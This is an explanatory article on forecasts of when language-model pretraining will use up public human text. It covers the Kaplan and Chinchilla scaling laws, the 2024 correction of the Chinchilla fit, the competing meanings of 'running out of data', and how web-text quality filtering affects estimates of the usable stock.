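# Forecasts of when language model training will exhaust public human text

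## Why training data came to be seen as a limit

Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict how a text continues by training on enormous quantities of writing. Most of this writing comes from the public web, and developers have enlarged their training collections much faster than people add text to the web. Since 2022 forecasters, chiefly at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, have tried to estimate when the collections will catch up with the supply. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated that developers would use up high-quality text by about 2024. A 2024 revision of the paper considered all usable public text and gave a median date of 2028.

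Both dates depend on the claim that a developer with more computing power also needs much more text to use it. In 2020 the leading research suggested nearly the opposite. Opinion changed in March 2022, after experiments on how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more text.

### Tokens, parameters and compute

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a parameter or weight, and training adjusts these strengths whenever the model makes a mistake (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

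Before training starts, software splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A token averages about 0.8 of an English word, so a novel of 100,000 words is about 125,000 tokens. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in the text, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token slightly more likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model for particular uses, but the forecasts concern pretraining, the stage that uses text in bulk.

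Researchers score a model in pretraining by its loss, which rises when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives that token a probability of about 13.5 per cent. The loss can never fall to zero because language is partly unpredictable. For example, many words could reasonably follow "She opened the".

The cost of training is a count of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave an approximation that the field still uses, of about six operations for each parameter and each token. Making the prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many again. With C for compute, N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens,

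C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The explainer *Thoughts on Chinchilla* (2023) calculates that 64 Nvidia H100 chips running for a week at half their peak speed deliver about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, for around $43,000. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens needs 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take the same chips about 31 weeks.

Under this formula, a developer with a fixed computing budget who doubles the number of parameters must halve the number of training tokens. A model that is too small cannot learn everything in the text, while one that is too large trains on too little text to make use of its size. The split that gives the lowest loss lies between these extremes, and researchers call it compute-optimal.

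Developers can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they cannot find the best split by trying several at full size. Instead, they rely on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to many small training runs and then extend to a large one. Most are power laws, in which multiplying one quantity by some factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. In the fits of Kaplan and colleagues, for example, every doubling of the parameters lowers the loss by about 5 per cent, provided the model has all the text it can use.

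### The advice of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found that larger models needed less text to reach a given loss. This implied that the way to reach a low loss with the least compute was to train a very large model and stop early, when its loss was still about 10 per cent above its eventual level.

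"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that as training compute grows, model size should grow much faster than the amount of data. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.73, where C is the training compute, and the best number of tokens only as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about five times as large and train it on about twice as much text. The paper suggested that "big models may be more important than big data".

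They also noticed that, with text growing so slowly, the loss predicted by their compute law would at some scale fall below the lowest loss their data law allowed for that much text. They estimated that this would happen at roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that the laws must break down there or earlier. In compute, that point is about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, which looked many orders of magnitude away in 2020. By the end of 2021, DeepMind had used about two thirds as much to train a single model, Gopher.

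Developers meanwhile followed the advice. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the law helped determine the size of GPT-3 and several later models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives the sizes of the largest models of the period, and the last column below comes from dividing figures in that paper.

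| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

From GPT-3 to MT-NLG, the number of parameters tripled while the amount of training text fell slightly, so developers who scaled models this way had no reason to worry about the supply of text.

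### What Chinchilla changed

The last row of the table shows the model that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used to test a different rule. They had first trained more than 400 smaller models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used several methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data.

In one experiment, Hoffmann et al. (2022) trained models of different sizes for four lengths of time each and found which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In another, they fixed compute at nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and varied model size within each. At each budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones were trained on too little text. The best number of parameters grew with compute C as C^0.50 in the first experiment and C^0.49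 in the second, and the best number of tokens as C^0.50 and C^0.51. Parameters and text should therefore grow in equal proportion, each with about the square root of compute.

They also fitted a single formula to the final losses of all these runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because language is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, N, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite number of tokens, D. The constants A, B, α and β come from the fit. Because the two penalties are separate terms, adding parameters does not reduce the penalty for too little text.

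With compute fixed, D equals C/(6N), so the loss depends only on N. The best split, where the loss is lowest, is the point at which αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. There, one per cent more parameters would lower the loss as much as one per cent more tokens. If α and β are about equal, as the fits suggest, N and D must rise together to keep the two sides equal.

From their experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model for Gopher's training compute, 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. Gopher has 280 billion. They used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on more than four times as much text as Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection, Chinchilla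 scored 65.1 per cent and Gopher 54.4. Chinchilla also beat MT-NLG, which has more than seven times as many parameters, on almost every test where the researchers could compare the two.

The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from the ratio of 1.4 trillion tokens to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues also projected the best amount of text for models with 400 million to 10 trillion parameters, and the ratio stayed between 20 and 23 throughout.

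Under the fitted formula, Gopher had too little training text for its number of parameters. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later re-estimated the formula's constants from the published results as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, Gopher's penalty is 0.050 for finite size and 0.132 for finite text, while Chinchilla's penalties are 0.081 and 0.075. One per cent more text would have lowered Gopher's loss nearly three times as much as one per cent more parameters.

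The comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla has weaknesses as a test of the rule. It involves only one pair of models, and Hoffmann and colleagues had no runs at intermediate sizes to check their extrapolation from 3 × 10^21 FLOP to a compute budget almost 200 times larger. They also used a newer version of the training algorithm for Chinchilla, which improved its results somewhat, so the way compute was split between model size and training data doesn't explain all of its advantage. Chinchilla was also trained on four times as much text, which made it more likely to have seen some of the test material, a risk they acknowledged for some of the language benchmarks. They therefore put more weight on tests such as MMLU, where they thought this risk was smaller and where Chinchilla has a wide lead.

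### Which law was right

How soon text runs out depends heavily on whether 0.27 or 0.5 is the right exponent, and later researchers found out why the two teams had disagreed. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how large an adjustment the training algorithm makes at each step and which developers normally lower towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had taken losses from partway through long runs, before the learning rate declined. Hoffmann and colleagues thought this made short runs on little text look worse than they were.

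Porian and colleagues tested that explanation with more than 900 training runs and found that it accounted for very little. They first reproduced the old result, with parameters growing as C^0.84 on a collection of filtered web pages, and then removed its flaws in turn. Kaplan and colleagues had left the model's last layer out of their count of compute, an omission that is small for large models and severe for tiny ones. Including it brought the exponent down to 0.71. The old runs also had a long opening phase in which the learning rate climbs from zero, and the smallest models needed extra text just to get through it. This inflated the amount of text that seemed best when compute was small, so that amount appeared to grow slowly as compute increased. A shorter opening phase gave 0.60. Matching the decline of the learning rate to the length of each run, the remedy of Hoffmann and colleagues,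 gave 0.57. Porian and colleagues reached 0.50, the Chinchilla value, only when they also tuned the settings of the training algorithm separately for each model size, and at that point they no longer needed the decline.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers and make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song used the formula from the Chinchilla experiments to simulate runs at the small sizes of the 2020 study, also leaving out the embedding parameters. They got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the 0.73 of the old law. On this account, the 2020 measurements were accurate for small models, and the mistake was extending them to models a hundred times larger, where embeddings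 are a negligible share of the parameters.

The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter has also held up. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the model sizes Hoffmann and colleagues reported differ by up to 15.2 per cent from those calculated from the models' designs. They redid the fit with three ways of counting parameters, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time.

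The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less universal than the square-root growth with compute. *Thoughts on Chinchilla* points out that the experiments support the square root across several collections of text, while the ratio can vary with the data and the design of the model. For instance, removing more duplicates from a collection may lower the best number of tokens for a given amount of compute, even though that number still grows with compute at the same rate. Besiroglu and colleagues cite later work that found a lower ratio to be best for higher-quality text. The ratio also accounts only for the compute used in training. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many developers now deliberately go far beyond 20 to get a small model that is cheap to run, which further raises the demand for text.

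### From a scaling rule to a shortage

If D = 20N and C = 6ND, then the number of tokens that a compute-optimal model needs is

D = √(20C/6).

For Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, this gives 1.4 trillion tokens. The square root mattered for the forecasts because it means that a developer who uses 100 times the compute needs 10 times the text. The table shows how much parameters and text must grow as compute increases, under this rule and the rule of 2020.

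| Compute grows by | Parameters, 2020 rule | Text, 2020 rule | Parameters, 2022 rule | Text, 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 10,000 times | 830 times | 12 times | 100 times | 100 times |

The new rule also raised the amount of text needed at existing compute budgets. Under the new rule, a run with Gopher's compute needed 1.4 trillion tokens, rather than the 300 billion Gopher was trained on. For a run with a hundred times that compute, the old rule implied about 1 trillion tokens and the new one 14 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that GPT-3, at its size, should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times what was used, and that a model with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion. They said these amounts were far beyond what anyone then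 used, and that developers would have to put effort into collecting data as well as engineering. They also expected more text to help only if its quality was high, which is one reason the earliest forecasts counted good text separately.

More parameters cannot make up for missing text, because the loss formula has separate penalties for limited parameters and limited text. With the re-estimated constants, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.97. If DeepMind had kept the text at 1.4 trillion tokens and enlarged the model without limit, the loss would not have fallen below 1.89, according to the formula. Getting closer to 1.82, the minimum that language itself imposes, would have required more text. This is an extrapolation from models with at most 16 billion parameters, but it illustrates what forecasters mean when they call data a bottleneck.

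The rule of 20 tokens per parameter refers to the tokens a model reads in training, so it gives the amount of distinct text needed only if the model reads each token once. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models this way in every run and left repeated reading to future work.

Within four months, in July 2022, a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist compared the new demand for data with the supply in an essay titled "chinchilla's wild implications". It argued that developers were close to running out of data for larger models. The essay circulated widely, and Villalobos and colleagues published their own forecast a few months later. Their 2022 paper summarised the essay's estimate as enough text for a model at most 1.6 times Chinchilla's scale.

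### The correction of 2024

The essay relied on a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted incorrectly. Besiroglu and colleagues, all at Epoch, discovered this in April 2024. They didn't have the original measurements, so they recovered 240 of them from a published chart by reading each dot's position and converting its colour to a loss. The formula with its 2022 constants fitted these points badly. It also implied that a developer should use around 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla and their other two methods supported that ratio.

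There were two causes. The constants in the body of the paper were rounded, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the text penalty by about 13 per cent at a typical 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the software that searched for the best constants stopped before it found them because of a poor choice of scale, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed. The early stop also explained why the reported margins of error were so narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that DeepMind would have needed some 600,000 training runs to justify such margins. In a web summary of their paper, they listed the July 2022 essay among the work that had relied on the faulty constants, along with several of Epoch's own analyses.

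The correction makes the shortage look less severe. For a given computing budget, the text needed grows with the square root of the ratio of tokens to parameters, so the faulty formula's 70 tokens per parameter requires nearly twice as much text as the corrected 20. The faulty formula also overstated the harm from having too little text. Finite text accounts for 0.142 of Chinchilla's loss in that formula and 0.075 in the corrected one. Anyone who used the 2022 constants to estimate the benefit of a larger collection therefore got almost double the corrected figure.

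Epoch's forecasts rely on the rule that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion. The experiments with fixed model sizes and with fixed budgets support this rule without using the formula that was fitted incorrectly, and the corrected formula now agrees with them. Under the corrected exponents, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for 9.4 times as much text, compared with 12.4 times under the faulty exponents and 3.5 times under the 2020 advice.

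## Defining what it means to run out

Training a model on a web page does not use the page up. Other developers can train on it too, and the same developer can reuse it for its next model. Burning oil does use it up, so forecasters can add up everyone's consumption to estimate when it will run out. Adding up the text that all AI companies train on would not give such a date. Running out of text therefore needs its own definition, and people who use the phrase often mean different events.

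### The event that the forecasts date

Epoch's forecasts concern the moment when a single training run would want as much text as the public web can supply. Let S(t) be the effective stock at time t: all public human text, minus what is too poor to train on, with an allowance for the benefit of reading the rest more than once. Let Dᵢ(t) be the dataset size of training run i. The exhaustion date is the earliest t at which

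max Dᵢ(t) ≥ S(t).

Training on text leaves it available to others, so the left-hand side is the largest value for any single user. For oil, it would be the sum over all users. Ten companies that each train on 30 trillion tokens are no closer to the exhaustion date than one company that does so, and two companies can exhaust the same stock, even in the same month.

The date is also conditional. Villalobos and colleagues extrapolated the growth of training datasets and of the stock of public text, and 2028 is the median year in which the two meet if past growth continues. If every developer decided in 2027 that more text was no longer worth the money, datasets would never grow to match the stock, even though the web would hold just as much text as before.

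Dataset size counts each token once, even if a model trains on it several times. A developer who makes three passes over a dataset of 10 trillion tokens trains the model on 30 trillion tokens in total. Each pass takes the same amount of computation, but while a model still learns something from repeated text, it generally learns less than it would from new text. Forecasters therefore measure the effective stock as the amount of new text that would produce an equally good model in one pass.

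This choice of unit makes the effective stock larger than the amount of good text that exists. No collection of distinct tokens could therefore equal it, although Villalobos and colleagues describe dataset sizes as approaching it. The comparison makes sense if the projected dataset size means the amount of text a developer would want if all of it were new. On that reading, the largest training run at the exhaustion date would use all the good text and repeat it for as long as repetition was worthwhile.

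### One web, several verdicts

A made-up example shows how this event differs from others that share its name. Suppose the public web holds 500 trillion tokens, of which 100 trillion are good enough to train on. Training on those 100 trillion repeatedly is as useful as training once on 300 trillion new tokens, so the effective stock is 300 trillion. These round figures are fairly close to Epoch's. The best 10 trillion of the good tokens come from books, journal articles and carefully edited reference works.

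A company called Alder trains a model on 60 trillion distinct tokens, reading each one once. It uses all of the best text and 50 trillion tokens of ordinary good text. Its rival, Birch, also trains on 60 trillion tokens, including all of the best text and the 40 trillion tokens of ordinary good text that Alder left out.

| Meaning of "run out" | Has it happened? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has trained on every usable page | Yes | Alder and Birch together cover all 100 trillion good tokens |
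| A run has used all of the best text | Yes, twice | Both datasets contain the same 10 trillion tokens |
| The largest run matches the effective stock | No | 60 trillion is a fifth of 300 trillion |
| More text no longer improves models | No | Alder would still gain from the text it left out |
| Progress in AI has stopped | Unknown | Counts of text cannot settle it |

The fourth verdict follows from the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. With the corrected constants, Alder's penalty for finite text is about 0.019. If it had the equivalent of 300 trillion new tokens, the penalty would be about 0.011. These figures extrapolate far beyond the runs used to fit the formula, but the shape of the curve matters more than the exact values. Under the formula, each increase in text of the same quality lowers the loss by less than the one before, but the gain never reaches zero, so Epoch's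 forecast cannot be the date when new text stops helping.

If Alder trained its next model on all 100 trillion good tokens, repeating them until they were worth 300 trillion, Alder would have exhausted the stock. Birch could do the same the next day with the same text.

The choice between the second and third meanings can move a date by a decade or more. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) gives a median date of 2024 for using up high-quality text. For the much larger stock of low-quality text, the median is 2032 or 2040, depending on how demand is projected. The paper uses the same set of demand projections for both kinds of text.

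### What speakers have meant

Even careful accounts of the forecast treat different events as the same. A December 2024 feature in Nature explained that by about 2028 the typical training set would be as large as the total stock of public online text, and then restated this as AI being likely to "run out of training data". The forecast compares the largest training sets, not typical ones, with the effective stock of the indexed web, about 400 trillion tokens at that date. The same article puts all the text on the internet at 3,100 trillion tokens.

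The best-known statement came that same month from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist. He told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end" because computing power is growing and the data is not, since "we have but one internet". He compared data to fossil fuel. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* ends the quotation with "now we've run out", but on stage he said that the field had reached "peak data" and that there would be no more.

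Sutskever's claim that data had peaked meant that the supply had stopped growing, not that any training run had used all of it. Oil production likewise peaks while a great deal of oil is still in the ground. His claim is close to a premise of Epoch's forecast, which allows the stock to grow by at most 10 per cent a year while datasets more than double. The comparison with fuel is misleading in one respect, because training does not consume the text.

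Sutskever was clearer in November 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In Patel's published transcript, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he says that "at some point" pretraining "will run out of data", which is "very clearly finite". He is describing a future event, which is much closer to what Epoch dates. He also doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, but that is a judgement about the benefits of scaling, and someone could hold it even if text were unlimited.

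Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, said in January 2025 that AI training had exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" and that this had happened "basically last year" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*). He was counting the whole internet, all books and every interesting video, which includes more than text and more than the public web. He gave no quantity and named no training run. His claim most naturally fits the first meaning in the table, that developers had already trained on everything worth using. If he meant a single run, the claim would be hard to reconcile with the datasets disclosed at the time. Meta's Llama 3 dataset, among the largest, had 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of Epoch's effective stock.

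Rogelberg compared Musk's date with Epoch's and called Epoch's forecast "slightly more conservative". But the two dates refer to different events, so Musk could be right about 2024 and Epoch about 2028.

In an episode of Goldman Sachs' *AI Exchanges* (2025) recorded on 25 September, the bank's chief data officer, Neema Raphael, was asked whether AI might one day run out of data. He replied, "We've already run out of data." As evidence, he cited a common hypothesis that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a strong model cheaply by training on another model's output. But this is evidence about what one developer chose to use, and a company might train on another model's output because it is cheap or convenient, even with plenty of unused human text still available.

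When the host asked whether the shortage would hold the technology back, Raphael said he did not think so, because computers can generate more data and companies hold a great deal of unused data. His colleague George Lee described the situation as having "exhausted one pool of data" with many others left. Together they asserted something like the first meaning in the table and denied the last.

Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, declared "No walls in sight!" in November 2025, after what he called a drastic improvement from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.0. Tramel (2026), a synthetic data researcher at Nvidia, put this remark next to Sutskever's from 2024 in a lecture at Berkeley, under the question "Is Pretraining Over?". The two remarks are compatible because Sutskever was talking about the supply of text and Vinyals about results, and a laboratory can get better results from pretraining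 without more text. Tramel titled a later part of the lecture "The Data Wall", so people who train models were still concerned about the shortage in 2026.

Others mean running out of a smaller stock, such as text in one language. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that China is running out of Chinese-language training data, because Chinese makes up only 1.3 per cent of web content. If Chinese made up the same share of Epoch's effective stock, there would be about 4 trillion tokens of it, just over a quarter of what Meta used for Llama 3. A developer who wanted only Chinese text could exhaust it years before anyone exhausted the whole web.

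### What a developer can do next

Suppose Alder has used the whole effective stock and its computing budget then grows tenfold. To use all of the new compute and keep to the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, Alder would need about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text. The extra text does not exist, but Alder can use the compute by training a model with ten times the parameters on the same tokens. Epoch calls this undertraining. The model still improves, though by less than it would with the same compute and more text, and Epoch expects the gains to level off eventually.

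It also costs more to use, because the arithmetic needed to produce each token grows with the number of parameters. Alder's model would cost ten times as much to run as its predecessor, rather than 3.2 times. Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who leads a group that audits training data, told Nature that growing models without growing their data tends to make AI slow and expensive. Rogelberg quotes Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's forecasters, as saying that developers can no longer scale up their models "efficiently" past the limit.

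In their 2024 summary, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch wrote that training on all public human text "would not necessarily lead to a complete halt of progress". Their paper opens with the starker claim that such text "cannot sustain scaling beyond this decade", but the two statements are consistent. The forecasters expected developers to need more than public human text and to turn chiefly to machine-written text, other kinds of data, and methods that learn more from each token.

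The forecasters were optimistic partly for economic reasons. AI companies were spending far more on computing than on data, and the forecasters expected that to reverse if data became scarcer than computing. They admitted that their case for the alternatives was mostly qualitative, which makes it weaker evidence than their counts of text. Villalobos told Nature that he didn't think anyone at the large AI companies was panicking, "or at least they don't e-mail me if they are".

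In November 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated about a 20 per cent chance that a lack of training data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. They wrote in the same article that, on current trends, developers would inevitably exhaust the stock. They thought a slowdown much less likely than exhaustion because researchers had never needed to use this kind of data sparingly, and so had probably not tried many easy ways to save it.

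The 20 per cent came from a poll of some of Epoch's staff, not from the forecasting model. The researchers combined the answers by taking the geometric mean, which multiplies n answers together and takes the nth root. This gives less weight to high answers than an ordinary average does. Answers of 5, 20 and 80 per cent, for example, have a geometric mean of 20 and an ordinary average of 35. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a lower chance, 10 per cent, that scaling would stagnate for lack of data.

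## Deciding which text is good enough to count

An estimate of the effective stock starts with a count of all public text, whatever its quality. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, held 130 trillion tokens. They put the indexed web, the pages that search engines list, at 510 trillion, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, and the whole web at 3,100 trillion. Their forecast uses the indexed web, whose size they estimated by multiplying about 250 billion pages by about 7,000 bytes of text per page and a quarter of a token per byte. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens, while the 510 trillion is the median of a simulation that varies each factor over a range.

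Much of this text is useless for training because web pages are full of menus, adverts, machine-generated lists of keywords and copies of other pages. Forecasters have to decide what share of the raw stock to keep, and Epoch changed its method for doing this between 2022 and 2024.

### The recipe of 2022

There was little research on how text quality affects a model when Villalobos and colleagues made their first forecast, so they relied on the judgment of people who build training sets. As a working definition, they counted text as high-quality if it had already passed some test of usefulness, such as professional standards for scientific papers and news articles, review by dedicated editors for Wikipedia articles, or upvotes from readers for some web pages.

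They then looked at the contents of three well-known collections: The Pile, which is public; MassiveText, which DeepMind assembled for Gopher; and the training data of Google's PaLM model. About half of the text came from the web, including filtered pages and social media conversations. Books made up 15 to 20 per cent, scientific papers 10 to 20 per cent, and code and news less than 10 per cent each.

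The researchers estimated how much text of three of these kinds existed:

| Kind of text | Main inputs | Estimate in words |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 10 to 30 million digital books of 100,000 words, averaged with a lower estimate from publishing rates | 0.62 to 1.8 trillion |
| Scientific papers | Up to 170 million papers of 6,000 words | 0.6 to 1 trillion |
| Code | 21 to 65 terabytes on GitHub, about a quarter of it current source code, at 200 billion words per terabyte | 0.32 to 4.2 trillion |

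Books, papers and code together come to between 1.5 and 7 trillion words. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that these sources would make up 30 to 50 per cent of a good collection, and divided by that share to estimate the size of the whole. Dividing the lowest total by the highest share, and the highest total by the lowest share, gives a range of 3 to 23 trillion words. Their model gave a central estimate of 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 4.6 to 17 trillion words.

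This calculation capped the total using the supply of books, papers and code, without counting good web pages. It assumed that these sources made up about 30% to 50% of the training text and that most of the rest came from the web. The cap made sense only if a model needed that mixture.

### Filtered web text against curated text

In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) tested whether it did. The team, mainly from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the company LightOn, cited Epoch's forecast as one reason to doubt that developers could keep relying on curated sources.

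The team started with every Common Crawl release up to early 2023. They dropped pages on a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, extracted the main text of each remaining page and kept only English, which left 48 per cent of the documents. Simple rules then removed pages with heavy repetition, odd lengths or too many symbols, and cut stray lines such as navigation buttons. That left 23 per cent of the original documents. Finally, they removed near-copies of whole documents and any passage of more than 50 tokens that appeared elsewhere. Just over a tenth of the original documents remained, about 5 trillion tokens. The team excluded Wikipedia, the preprint site arXiv and other common sources of curated text.

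Researchers compared RefinedWeb with The Pile by training models of the same design on equal amounts of each and averaging their accuracy on six sets of questions. With 1 billion parameters, the RefinedWeb model scored 56.2 per cent and the Pile model 53.4; with 3 billion, the scores were 59.8 and 57.9. Larger models trained on 350 billion tokens of RefinedWeb matched OpenAI's GPT-3 series at similar training compute.

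Part of The Pile's deficit came from poor cleaning. When the researchers ran their own filters and deduplication over The Pile, they removed 66 per cent of it, and the smaller model's score rose to 55.2, a point behind RefinedWeb. C4, an older collection of filtered web pages, scored 55.7 without any further cleaning. The experiments suggest that well-cleaned web text is about as good as well-cleaned curated text, at least for general questions in English. Rough parity was enough for the forecast, because there is far more web text than curated text. The team still used some curated text for its own large models. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that it made up 16 per cent of their 3.5-trillion-token mix.

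Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) provided a stronger test in *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), which let researchers compare ways of filtering Common Crawl while everything else about training stayed fixed. In one experiment, they replaced a third of each web collection with Wikipedia, books, papers, code and answers from the Stack Exchange sites. They averaged scores over 22 tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect answers. The curated text raised the average from 23.7 to 25.9 for C4 and from 25.1 to 26.5 for RefinedWeb, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 for their own, more strictly filtered collection.

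Curated text still improved on RefinedWeb, but a better filter removed the advantage, except in code and mathematics. Models trained on the DCLM collection did poorly at both, and Li and colleagues added specialized collections of each for their largest run.

The same project cast doubt on the idea of quality behind the 2022 recipe. Li and colleagues kept only the 20 per cent of pages with the highest PageRank, a measure of how much other pages link to them. A model trained on those pages did worse than one trained on text that had passed only the basic rules. The researchers also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in choosing training text. After these studies, "good" text came to mean text that raises a model's test scores, whatever its origin.

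### Where 10 to 40 per cent came from

Once ordinary web pages could count, Epoch needed to know what share of them to include. One source was *When Less is More* (Marion, Wang and colleagues, 2023), in which researchers at the AI company Cohere and its research lab studied how much of an already filtered crawl a developer could discard without harming the resulting model.

Their best method used perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns a passage high probability. They scored every passage with a large model, then trained small models, mostly of 124 million parameters, on only the passages with the lowest, middle or highest scores. The lowest-perplexity passages, which are the easiest to predict, made the worst training text. Training on the middle half worked best, and gave 0.97 per cent lower perplexity on unseen text than training on everything. Training on only the middle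 30 per cent lowered it by 0.80 per cent.

Marion and colleagues also reported that the text they started with was about 20 per cent of a Common Crawl snapshot. Villalobos and colleagues halved this figure and took the resulting 10 per cent to be the share of the snapshot that gave the best model.

The calculation is based on a misreading. Marion and colleagues sampled 20 per cent of the snapshot at random because training so many models on all of it was impractical. The text they left out was therefore just as good on average. Their experiment supports keeping 30 to 50 per cent of text that has already passed basic filters, not just 10 per cent of the original snapshot.

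The forecasters also estimated that RefinedWeb's filters removed about 30 per cent of the text, while Penedo and colleagues report 50.8 per cent. From this evidence, the forecasters estimated that 10 to 40 per cent of deduplicated web text is good enough to count.

The two errors have opposite effects, and correcting both gives the same range. RefinedWeb's rules kept about 49 per cent of the English text. If the perplexity filter then kept 30 to 50 per cent of that, 15 to 25 per cent of the original would remain. This assumes that the two filters remove different text, which neither team tested.

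The perplexity result also comes from a setting that favors discarding text. The smallest models were trained on about 33 billion tokens from a collection of 7.6 billion, so a model limited to half the collection went through that half almost nine times. At 1.5 billion parameters, even discarding text at random sometimes worked better than keeping all of it.

Applying the range to the median estimate for the indexed web gives 51 to 204 trillion tokens of usable text, or 5 to 20 times the total of about 10 trillion from the 2022 recipe. In their summary of the new forecast, Villalobos and colleagues attribute a fivefold increase to filtered web text. Repeated passes over the same text account for the rest of the rise to 300 trillion.

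### What later filters kept

Open datasets published since then provide a check on the range. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection that the company Hugging Face built from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. Removing adult sites, non-English text and obvious junk left 36 trillion tokens. Deduplicating each snapshot separately reduced this to 20 trillion, and further filtering rules reduced it to 15 trillion.

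They then made a much smaller collection, FineWeb-Edu, by selecting educational pages. Meta's Llama 3 scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the researchers used these scores to train a classifier, a small program that could rate the whole collection with little computation. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 350 billion tokens of this text, scored 37 per cent on MMLU and 57 per cent on ARC, a set of school science questions. The same model trained on as much ordinary FineWeb text scored 33 and 46 per cent.

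How much text counts as good depends largely on the classifier's cut-off score. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that lowering the cut-off from 3 to 2 increases the text kept from FineWeb from 1.3 trillion tokens to 5.4 trillion. Those amounts are 9 and 36 per cent of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, so changing one classifier's cut-off by a single point covers almost all of Epoch's range.

Which text counts as good also depends on the test. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic text and code, while the model trained on ordinary FineWeb was better at predicting broad web text and posts from sites such as Reddit and 4chan.

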